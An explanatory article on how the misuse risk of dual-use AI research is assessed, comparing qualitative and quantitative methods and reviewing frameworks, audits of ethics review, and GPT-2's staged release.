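# Qualitative and quantitative risk assessment of dual-use AI research

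## Dual-use AI research and the two ways of assessing its risk

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Export law uses the term "dual-use" for goods with both civil and military applications. The broader meaning comes mostly from biology. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, described how the techniques used to develop new medicines could also be used to produce biological weapons. AI research raises the same problem, since a language model that can write fundraising appeals for a charity can also write them for a scammer.

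Taken literally, the definition covers almost everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that a kitchen knife would qualify, though it would be strange to blame the manufacturer for a stabbing. They suggest that the term could be narrowed by requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. They think powerful generative AI research belongs under "dual-use research of concern", the label biologists use for work that needs special oversight.

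*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) instead defines dual use by intent, as the malicious reuse of code, data or models that someone developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes a translation program that reproduces gender stereotypes, because nobody intends the harm. It also excludes tools whose main purpose is harmful from the start. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), a survey report, uses a broader definition that includes unintended consequences. Assessors of dual-use research try to judge misuse risk, which follows the narrower definition. It is the chance that someone deliberately uses a result or system to cause harm, combined with how bad that harm would be.

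### The decisions an assessment serves

Researchers and their institutions have to decide whether to do a study, whether to publish it, and whether to release the code, the data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company has to decide whether to deploy a system. Some of these decisions are easier to reverse than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, warns that the options for rolling back a release are severely limited once the weights are widely available. An assessment that supports publishing a paper may therefore be far too weak to support releasing the weights that go with it.

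Choosing when to assess risk is also difficult. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues for assessment early in the research process, because AI is so hard to govern afterwards. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed 48 language-technology researchers and found that those who considered misuse did so mainly while developing ideas and writing up, and less after submitting the paper. Early assessors have the most options but the least information, because potential harms are often easier to identify once the code or model exists.

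Biology has set stages for assessing risk. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research, requires scientists whose work might make a biological agent more dangerous to complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before they apply for federal money. A fuller analysis follows if an agency is considering the proposal, and journals may review the resulting manuscript more strictly. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A separate interagency group will monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

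### Capability, risk and added risk

Whether an AI model's capabilities lead to harm depends on who wants to use it, what else that person needs, and which defences stand in the way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrated this distinction between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is much smaller in the liner Queen Elizabeth than in a rowboat.

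The risk of a piece of research differs from the risk of a model. A paper that releases no model can still be dangerous if it explains a method that works on other people's systems. An experiment on a very capable model may add no risk if anyone can already buy access to that model and the experiment reveals nothing new about it.

That last case depends on baseline risk, the risk that would exist without the research or system in question. Added risk is the risk that the research or system adds to that baseline. Much of the literature calls it marginal risk, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as central to many analyses of AI models. NIST restricts its guidance to added risk and tells developers to consider the tools that malicious actors already have.

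With AI systems, added risk often comes through uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task when using the system. Uplift alone is not risk, since a tool could double novices' success at a task no one attempts. The baseline, meaning the risk without the system, may also be unknown. Touzet and colleagues note that data are lacking even for existing dangers to which AI doesn't contribute. The baseline also changes over time. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, they can accept ten small increases in risk one at a time, even though they would reject the total.

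### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick, two risk consultants, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer fills one row of a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the entire table, which they wrote as a set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence" to the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence". Multiplication gives a 60% chance of losing two things and a 3% chance of losing forty the same value, 1.2, but anyone who has to prepare for the loss of forty will want to know which risk they face. Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average is not enough for a decision maker who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. Instead of multiplying,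 Kaplan and Garrick ranked the scenarios by damage and added up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The resulting curve shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

Critics of an early reactor study had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a row called "other" for every scenario the analyst has not thought of. The analyst gives this row a probability too, based partly on the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. For general-purpose AI models, this row could be large because people use them in fields their developers never considered.

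"Probability" in this scheme means a degree of belief, while "frequency" means a count over repeated trials. Kaplan and Garrick explained a probability of 0.632 as the confidence one would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Defining probability this way allows an analyst to assign one to an event that has never occurred, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is good.

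The three questions can be answered without numbers, however. As Paté-Cornell explains, qualitative and quantitative analysts both start by identifying how things could go wrong. Qualitative analysts then report the result in adjectives, while quantitative analysts report it in probabilities of loss.

### One project in five forms

Suppose some botanists train a model that estimates where a photograph of a wild orchid was taken. They want to release the weights so that volunteers can map thousands of old photographs. Plant collectors could use the same weights to find rare orchids and dig them up. The scenario is a theft of this kind within a year of release, and all the numbers are invented.

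| Form of assessment | How likely? | How bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | "Possible, but collectors already trade locations and wardens watch the best-known sites" | "Serious for a small colony" |
| Rating | Low | Medium |
| Numerical bands | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 plants |
| Single estimates | 3% | 40 plants |
| Distributions | Median 3%; 90% interval from about 1% to about 10% | Median 40 plants; 90% interval from 15 to 90 |

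Published AI papers often assess risk in narrative form. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how models with known security flaws spread through other software, is typical. It says that defenders could use the findings to build auditing tools, that attackers could use them to look for weak points, and that the researchers published because "the benefits outweighed the harms". Readers can follow this reasoning but cannot tell how likely or how large the harm would have had to be to change the decision.

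Ratings let assessors rank qualitative judgements. Kaffee and colleagues asked respondents to rate the vulnerability of various language-processing tasks to misuse from 1 to 5. Applications of language processing averaged 4.3, and information retrieval and text mining averaged 2.7. The assessment is still qualitative, because the scale did not define how much misuse a 4 represents. Official rules can also describe likelihood in words rather than numbers. The U.S. Government counts research as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

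To combine two ratings, assessors commonly use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood categories along one side, severity categories along the other, and an overall rating in each cell. The botanists' "low" and "medium" might meet in a cell marked "moderate". A matrix is quick and easy to read, but merging the two scales introduces mathematical flaws. If the categories have numerical boundaries, the assessment becomes semi-quantitative. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places dangers as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on a single matrix. Even a band as wide as 1% to 10% can be proved wrong. If thefts followed half of all such releases, the botanists' band would be wrong, but a rating of "low" could probably still be defended.

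The single estimate of 3% is the product of the probabilities of three steps: someone tries the tool for this purpose during the year (30%), the tool leads that person to a real and unguarded colony (25%), and the thief gets away with the plants (40%). Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they can be multiplied as 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.03. Paté-Cornell gives this rule as p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers developed for nuclear power plants, applies the rule to whole systems of possible failures.

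The botanists will not know those three figures exactly, so they can give each an uncertainty interval, which is a range they believe contains the true value, along with how confident they are that it does. They might be 90% confident that each true figure lies between half and double their estimate. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each step from its range, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times to see how the results spread. If the draws follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the products fall between about 1% and 10%. Their average is nearly 4%, a little above the original estimate, because doubling a number moves it further than halving does.

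This interval assumes that the three errors are independent. But if the tool works better than the botanists think, more collectors will try it and more of them will succeed. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from about 0.4% to 24%. Paté-Cornell, who favours quantitative methods, objects to qualitative analysis mainly because it generally omits such dependencies. A simulation also omits them unless the analyst includes them, and Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave them out.

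The table also leaves out the baseline risk of theft. Suppose wardens have recorded thefts in two of the past twenty years, which suggests a yearly chance of about 10%. If the tool led to additional, independent thefts, the yearly chance of at least one theft would rise to 12.7%. If it only saved a long walk for thieves who would have stolen anyway, the release would add almost nothing to the risk.

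None of the five forms is enough to decide whether to release, either. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a rational person takes one only for the benefits that come with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less risk. The 3% risk is therefore too high if a version that names only the county would serve the volunteers equally well.

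### Why the choice of method matters

A motor insurer can tell from its claims if its method of assessing risk is poor. Assessors of misuse get far less feedback, partly because serious misuse is rare. Ten years without an incident would have a probability of about 90% if the yearly chance of one were 1%, and about 60% if it were 5%, so a decade without incidents would do little to show which estimate was right.

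The people involved also adapt, unlike a corroding pipe. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away access. An attacker whose first hundred attempts fail can use what they learned in the next one, so an analyst who treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. A rating of "low" can also go out of date as attackers learn.

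The evidence is also thin. NIST points out that realistically imitating a malicious actor can be too dangerous or unethical, and that test results may not carry over to the real world. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of AI safety research priorities, the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The survey also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can leave some risks neglected. The structured techniques that nuclear and aviation engineers use for harms that have not yet occurred are still not common in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence that current practices are effective in the real world.

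Whichever method assessors pick, they have to fill these gaps with expert judgement. In a rating, they express that judgement in a word such as "low", and Paté-Cornell suspects that their feelings and wishes are mixed into it. In a calculation, they make a separate judgement for each input, so a critic can dispute the 25% without disputing the 40%. Touzet and colleagues, who also argue for numbers, warn that people tend to give figures too much weight, especially when the figures look precise.

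## How qualitative assessments of misuse are made

Committees and researchers have drawn up procedures that fix which questions an assessor must answer before giving a research proposal a qualitative rating such as "low". Without those answers, nobody else could check the rating. Biologists began drawing up such procedures before AI researchers did.

### Lists and factors from biology

The simplest procedure is to list the kinds of research that raise concern. In the Fink report, the National Research Council named seven classes of "experiments of concern", all involving microbes, and defined each class by its result. Some of these experiments would defeat vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests. Others would make a microbe more harmful, help it spread or infect new hosts, or make it easier to use as a weapon.

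The Council proposed that researchers state on a form whether a planned experiment fell into one of the classes. Their institution's biosafety committee, which already reviewed genetic engineering work, would then weigh the potential benefits against the danger. The committee could approve the project, reject it if existing rules forbade it, or refer it to a national advisory committee. The Council wanted this review done early because scientists often describe their results to colleagues long before submitting a paper. It left journals to review finished papers voluntarily.

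Biologists can usually tell whether an experiment belongs to one of the seven classes on the National Research Council's list. Weighing its benefits against its dangers is much harder, and the Council left it to the national committee to turn the classes into detailed guidelines. The Council didn't intend the list as a ban because, in its view, no one can separate legitimate research from research that deserves tight control in advance and by category. The list identified experiments for committees to examine, but it covered only the dangers its writers had foreseen, and they expected to add more.

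The US Department of Defense wanted to know which developments in synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) were most concerning. In the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a committee of 13 experts used four factors to compare eleven capabilities that the field might give an attacker.

| Factor | What the assessor considers | What raises concern |
|---|---|---|
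| Usability of the technology | Ease of use, pace of development, remaining barriers, combination with other technologies | Few technical barriers |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, scale of casualties, predictability of results | Wide harm with predictable effects |
| Requirements of actors | Expertise, resources, size of organisation | A few people with modest means could manage it |
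| Potential for mitigation | Ability to prevent, recognise and trace an attack, and to deal with its consequences | Weak or slow defences |

The committee drew on published research, outside experts and its own members' knowledge. For each factor, it placed a first capability on a line from low to high. Members then discussed where the second belonged in relation to the first, and continued until they had placed all eleven. A wide bar showed uncertainty or variety. When the bar for re-creating known pathogens was very wide, the committee split that capability into viruses and bacteria and rated each separately.

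Finally, the members divided the line for each factor into five categories, from low to high, without numbering them. "Medium" on one factor didn't have to mean the same as "medium" on another. They made a separate judgement for the overall ranking, which could not be calculated from the four ratings. They ranked three capabilities as the most worrying, two because the technology was already usable and one because its novelty made it hard to defend against.

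The National Academies rated capabilities by level of "concern" rather than "risk", because the committee had no intelligence about who might want to carry out an attack and so couldn't fully estimate its likelihood. The committee also didn't weigh the benefits of the research. Its ratings were purely relative, so if a far more dangerous capability emerged, the others might be rated lower even though they hadn't changed.

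### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Some critics replied that openness helps defenders, as it does when researchers publish flaws in software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the comparison with software holds, and provides a set of factors that an assessor can apply to a field or a single paper.

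The assessor first asks whether attackers could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another and, if not, whether they could understand a paper and put it to use. Publication most helps those who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. Code mainly helps less skilled people, while trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Withholding code used to prevent many people from applying a paper, but it stops fewer now that AI models can write the code.

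Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe tell assessors to ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This departs from a strict calculation of the risk a publication adds, but it stops every group from using the others to justify publishing.

The assessor then asks what defenders would gain. They may already know about the problem or be able to work it out themselves. If the publication alerts them to it, the assessor has to judge how many people would look for a solution, whether one exists and what it would cost to spread. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. By contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

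Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does. They give no rule for combining the factors, so an assessor who finds that many attackers are in the Goldilocks zone, and that a good but expensive defence exists, still has to decide which matters more. The factors also leave out the benefits of publication outside security, so the conclusion can only be one input to a decision.

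### Three stages, with spam as an example

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) is for assessing systems rather than publications. It divides the assessment of how likely people are to use a given system for a given malicious purpose into three stages. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a short version for policymakers.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
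|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can X do Y at all? | Red-teaming, in which testers play hostile users |
| Performance | How well does X do Y? | Benchmarks, experiments, comparisons of cost |
| Observed use | Do people use X for Y? | Monitoring by the provider, journalism, incident databases |

Suppose a company has built a language model and wonders whether people will use it for spam. The company first has to choose a specific misuse to assess, since a general-purpose model can be misused in very many ways. It asks forum moderators what troubles them and settles on advertisements disguised as comments from ordinary hobbyists.

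For the plausibility stage, two testers spend an afternoon trying to get such comments out of the model. They have agreed to count one convincing comment as success, and they get several. If they had failed, the company would have learned less, because a better prompt or some extra training might still have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest adding a safety margin by counting a misuse as plausible if the model comes close enough that better prompts or extra training could make up the difference.

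The company then measures performance on a test forum, with moderators who have agreed to take part. They judge 100 comments from an old template, 100 from an older model that anyone can download and 100 from the new model. The moderators leave up 10 of the template comments, 60 from the older model and 65 from the new one. The new model looks more than six times as effective as the template, but it is barely better than the model spammers can already download.

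Whether the new model helps a spammer also depends on which costs the assessor includes. If 100 comments cost 10 cents to generate with the older model and 30 cents with the new one, each surviving comment costs about 0.17 cents with the older model and 0.46 cents with the new one, so a spammer would have little reason to switch. But if every comment also needs a fresh account costing 5 cents, each surviving comment costs about 8.5 cents with the older model and 8.2 cents with the new one, which makes the new model slightly cheaper.

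Real assessments have gone wrong by omitting the comparison. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students got chatbots to answer questions about dangerous pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the media, although nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with a search engine. A better example of performance testing is a field experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion.

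After release, the spam assessors study observed use. In three months the company finds 40 accounts producing disguised advertising. It records who is doing this, how often and in what form, and finds that most are small shops writing fake product reviews. The company had been worried about professional spammers on forums, and now adds fake reviews to the misuses it tests. Surprises like this are common in security. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

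The 40 accounts are only the ones the company caught. It can't see anyone who runs a downloaded model at home, and the spammers it misses may differ from those it finds.

The company can now say that this kind of spam is plausible, that the model offers spammers little advantage over existing tools, and that some misuse of a slightly different kind is happening. It doesn't yet have a risk rating, because the stages cover only likelihood, CSET leaves severity to other research, and there is no formula for combining the three answers. The procedure produced plenty of numbers, but the company still has to judge what they imply about future misuse.

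### NIST's steps for developers

The draft guidance from NIST is voluntary and has developers start before they train a model. It covers everything from planning to public disclosure, but the assessment itself comes down to five steps:

1. Forecast what the model will be able to do, using evidence from similar models already in use.
2. Write "threat profiles". Each one names an attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model would help with each task, and the harm itself.
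3. Estimate the likelihood and impact for each profile, allowing for the number and motives of attackers, the tools they already have and the barriers they face.
4. Test the model, starting with cheap tests and moving to more precise ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying.
5. Ask a red team to get around the safeguards, and compare its skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker.

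In the spam case, the steps might be writing comments, opening accounts, getting past moderators and persuading someone to buy. The model clearly helps with writing comments and perhaps with getting past moderators. Listing these steps separately keeps an assessor from treating a fluent comment as a completed fraud.

The output is a written assessment for each profile, which the developer uses to choose safeguards. NIST recommends both qualitative and quantitative estimates where possible. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, so two developers could follow every step, reach the same findings and make opposite decisions. It also suggests that developers compare their past predictions with what similar models led to, which would give them some of the feedback that assessors of misuse usually lack.

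Some recent procedures convert written assessments into scores. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, project leaders first describe in writing what hazardous information their work might produce. They later rate likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a risk matrix turns the averaged scores into a recommendation. For example, the recommendation for a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 is to publish without the methods or sensitive data. According to the guidelines themselves, chances of 0.01% and 1% can fall into the same category, even though the expected harm would differ by a factor of 100.

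### The case for qualitative assessment, and the objections

Qualitative assessors can begin before there is any data. The Fink committee could identify experiments that nobody had yet done, and NIST's threat profiles are written before the model exists. Quantitative assessors can also start this early. Paté-Cornell points out that they can base probabilities on expert judgement and on similar systems elsewhere, as the designers of the first nuclear power plants did with Navy submarine reactors. The main advantage of qualitative methods at this stage is speed. The first form in the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* typically takes less than half an hour, so an institution can screen every project and reserve slower assessments for a few. This helps only if the screening is good, and early forecasts of an AI model's capabilities are often poor.

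A narrative assessment can also account for context and intent. The same experiment may be reasonable in one laboratory and reckless in another, and a reviewer can say so without defining a variable for the difference. But reviewers often know very little about intent. The 2018 committee admitted this when it declined to call its results "risk". Lacking this knowledge, other reviewers assume that attackers think as they do, an error that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring.

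Open-ended discussion and testing can turn up scenarios that no numerical model contains. The spam company discovered the fake reviews by looking at what people did, and no calculation about forum comments would have revealed them. This is probably the best of the arguments, but experts can't discuss a misuse that none of them has thought of, and the National Academies noted that the list of malicious uses of biology is almost limitless. Since quantitative analysts also start from scenarios, the argument supports doing qualitative work first but gives little guidance on whether to add quantitative work afterward.

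A word like "low" avoids the false precision of a figure such as 3.2%. The 2018 committee found it easier to agree because its categories had no numerical meaning, and said this had no drawback, since it only wanted a ranking. That is fair for a ranking, but if the question is whether to release a model, two experts may agree on "medium" while one is thinking of 1% and the other of 20%. The shared word may then hide a disagreement that would change the decision.

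Paté-Cornell suspects that assessors let their wishes influence their ratings, and she objects because she holds that a risk analysis should consist of facts and be independent of what the decision maker wants. The Fink procedure is open to this criticism because one committee judges the danger and weighs it against the benefits in the same discussion, so a member who values the research can call the danger small. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors are less open to it because they set aside the wider benefits of publication. The 2018 framework is also less open to it. Using numbers doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Paté-Cornell acknowledges that experts who supply probabilities may also try to steer the decision towards their own preferences.

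Her second objection concerns trade-offs. Suppose the spam company can afford only one new safeguard. One would reduce fake reviews from "high" to "medium", and the other would reduce both forum spam and fraudulent emails from "medium" to "low". The company can't tell from the ratings which is the better purchase, because they don't show how far apart the categories are. Similarly, a ranking like the one from 2018 doesn't show whether the worst problem is slightly worse than the second or a hundred times worse.

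Her main objection, that qualitative analysis generally omits dependencies, also applies to safeguards. Suppose a spam filter and human moderators each miss 10% of fake comments. If their errors are independent, 1% of the comments get past both. If both miss the same ones because the writing is fluent, 10% do. An assessor who sees two good safeguards and writes "very low" has assumed independence, probably without noticing.

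The 2018 committee noticed that its factors depended on one another. For example, needing a large organisation affects two factors, because it makes an attack both harder to carry out and easier to detect. The National Academies gave this dependence as a reason not to use numbers, since adding up scores would mislead and a better model would be much more complicated. Paté-Cornell treats it as a reason to calculate. Her position seems stronger where someone can estimate how closely the factors are linked, since critics can then dispute that estimate like any other input. Where nobody can, the calculation will contain a guess, and experts discussing the overlap may do no worse. But they need to write down how they allowed for it so that others can tell whether they did.

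Paté-Cornell accepts qualitative judgement in emergencies, when surgeons and pilots must rely on their training, and in cases where the right action seems obvious. The spam company doesn't need a probability to decide to close the 40 accounts. A probability would be more useful if the company were deciding whether to release the model's weights, because it could never take them back.

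## What audits and cases show about misuse review in AI research

Assessors can ask all the right questions about misuse without changing how researchers work. Two audits from 2026 checked what researchers did. One followed papers rejected by a conference to wherever they appeared next, and the other looked for precautions against misuse in papers about hacking programs.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

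Reviewers at the large AI conferences can tick a box to flag a paper for ethical concerns. One of them, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, collected 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with at least one flag. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

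Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Authors often then try another conference, where the reviewers may never learn of the flag. They also tend to change the title, the abstract or even the coauthors, which makes the papers hard to trace. Nishi and colleagues searched a publication database for similar papers, read the 601 most likely matches by hand, and kept the 446 they were confident were resubmissions.

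For each one, they compared the reviewer's concern with the relevant parts of both versions. If the concern was privacy, removing names from the data counted as a change to the research, but adding a paragraph about limitations did not.

| What changed in the resubmission | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
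| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

Only 76 papers (17%) changed their methods or procedures. Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers to find out why so few did. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. In most of these histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

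An author who ignores a flag therefore has a fair chance that no later reviewer will raise the problem. If each reviewer had a one in four chance of raising it, a new panel of four would miss it about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The real miss rate is probably higher, because the sample includes only papers that somebody flagged and so overstates how often reviewers notice problems.

Nishi and colleagues also invited the people who wrote the 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a coin flip. Three people are too few to represent the field, but their answers fit the pattern in the resubmissions.

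The 17% figure covers ethics flags of all kinds, not just concerns about misuse. The ICML 2026 review form, which *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces, lets reviewers choose between categories such as discrimination, privacy, research practice and legal compliance, as well as "inappropriate potential applications". Only four of the 25 ICLR histories concerned harmful applications, and Nishi and colleagues give no separate result for misuse across the 446 papers.

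The figure may also understate the influence of flags, because the search could not find authors who abandoned a project after one. If 100 of the 1,411 untraced papers disappeared for that reason, counting them as changes would raise the share from 17% to 32%. The study also leaves out about 640 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors had the strongest reason to satisfy the reviewers. However, some of the 76 may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag. The audit does establish that a flag on a rejected paper usually has no visible effect on the research when the paper reappears.

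### Papers about hacking agents

Misuse is harder to overlook when research produces a program that breaks into computers. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited papers that present autonomous hacking agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out attacks on a target system. Companies can use these agents to find weaknesses in their own systems, but criminals can also use them to attack others. The audit covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, with 35 from a database of published research and 19 from preprints that cited two early papers in the field.

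Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven aspects of ethics. They took these mostly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 US framework for ethics in computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. One researcher coded all the papers, two language models coded them again as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

Of the papers reviewed, 31 (57%) recognised dual use, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete measure against it. These measures included restricting access to the code, reporting a new flaw to the company that could fix it, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 7 reported a concrete measure, 9 offered only general security advice, and 15 offered neither.

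In 91% of the papers, researchers explained how they kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment, for example by running it on an isolated network. But those precautions apply only during the experiment and don't prevent misuse by someone who later downloads the code.

The papers also contained little that resembles a risk assessment. Twenty-four (44%) mentioned both harms and benefits, but only 4 (7%) explicitly weighed one against the other and stated a decision. Nine (17%) discussed how future models would affect the agent's performance, and most of those mentioned only the improvement. Just two (4%) added that better models would also make misuse worse. This omission is strange because anyone can connect an old agent to a new model, so an agent that rarely succeeded in 2023 may have become dangerous since then without any change to its code.

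These figures describe what authors reported, and some may have done more than they wrote down. In 43% of the papers, the authors didn't state whether their code was available, so some may have withheld it to prevent misuse. Happe and Cito calculated that the share of papers with countermeasures rises from 15% to 70% if every paper without a public release counts as having taken a precaution and general security advice counts too. That assumption is very generous, since researchers have many other reasons not to publish code, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as mitigation.

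Not every release without a countermeasure was a mistake. Only one of the papers reported a new vulnerability. The rest mostly automated known attacks, against which ordinary security measures may be enough. The researchers could have argued this by comparing their agents with the tools criminals already have. Few of them weighed harms against benefits, so readers usually can't tell whether they had considered the question.

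### What conferences ask for

Most of the 54 papers predate the conference rules for 2026, so the audit can't show whether the rules work, but it shows how much practice would have to change to meet them. The table compares the six conferences' rules with what Happe and Cito found.

| Item | Conferences requiring it | Conferences encouraging it or requiring it in some cases | Practice in the 54 papers |
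|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | 2 | 2 | 37% |
| Analysis of harms and benefits | 3 | 2 | 44% name both, 7% weigh them |
| Mitigations | 1 | 3 | 15% report a concrete one against misuse |
| Discussion of misuse | 0 | 2 | 57% |

All six venues reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply with their rules. The strictest, USENIX Security, asks authors to analyse who might be affected, explain their decision to go ahead, and either mitigate the harms or list those that remain. But none requires every author to discuss misuse. Many authors already describe possible harms, and Happe and Cito suspect that this will be enough to satisfy most of the rules, even if the authors don't prevent any of those harms.

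USENIX Security's experience so far gives some support to that suspicion. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the conference made ethics sections compulsory in 2025 and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. They also interviewed 10 senior and 10 junior security researchers. More than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, but two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

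The interviews also help explain why so much review comes late. Ethics committees at these conferences see a paper only after the researchers have done the work, and they can recommend rejection but not impose it. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee earlier, but at least four senior ones thought there weren't enough people to make that possible. One conference had offered early consultations but stopped because hardly anyone used them. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one leading conference and accepted at another.

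In 2020 NeurIPS, a large AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) examined all 1,898 statements. Half had 138 words or fewer, and about 10% of the papers effectively opted out by saying, for instance, that the requirement was "not applicable". The share was 25% among theoretical papers, for which the organisers had explicitly allowed this. Some authors took the task seriously. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, for example, included a statement of more than 4,000 words.

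In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements NeurIPS required. They concluded that researchers had most likely written them near the end of their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement so late. In one statement, researchers argued, without measuring the added risk, that their method only improved on existing capabilities and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse them.

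The incentives were also weak. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, although it could reject papers on ethical grounds. In 2021 it replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asks whether authors have discussed negative impacts.

The survey by Kaffee and colleagues showed a similar gap between concern and action. 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. The results are dated because respondents answered between April and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Another 208 people started the questionnaire but didn't finish it, and they may well have cared less about the subject than those who did.

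### GPT-2: holding back a model and watching

Audits provide little information about individual judgements. OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2 is the best-known early case. The company was worried about misleading news, impersonation and automated spam. It had samples of the model's writing, some of them convincing, but no record of anyone misusing a comparable system. On Goldstein and Sastry's three stages, OpenAI had evidence that misuse was plausible but very little evidence about performance or observed use.

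OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers. In one of the researchers' experiments, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI reported in November that it had so far found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, others had begun to copy the model, including two computer science graduates who released their own version in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

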